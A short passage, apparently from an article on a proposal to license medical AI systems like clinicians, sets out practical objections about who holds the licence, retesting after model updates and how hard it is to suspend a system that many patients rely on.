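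The objections are mostly practical. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published with the original proposal, calls it a "clever thought experiment" and asks who would be responsible and whether regulators have the expertise. It isn't obvious which company should hold the licence if one builds the underlying model, another adapts it for medicine and a third adds software.

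A licence also assumes that the practitioner stays roughly the same, but a company can replace a model in an afternoon. A yearly test would leave months in which patients used a version that nobody had examined, so the board would need to retest after every significant update.

An AI system is also harder to suspend than a doctor. Colleagues can take over a suspended doctor's patients, but if a board suspends a system that renews prescriptions for half a million people, all of them need another prescriber in the same week. Suspending the system becomes harder for a regulator as the health service depends on it more.
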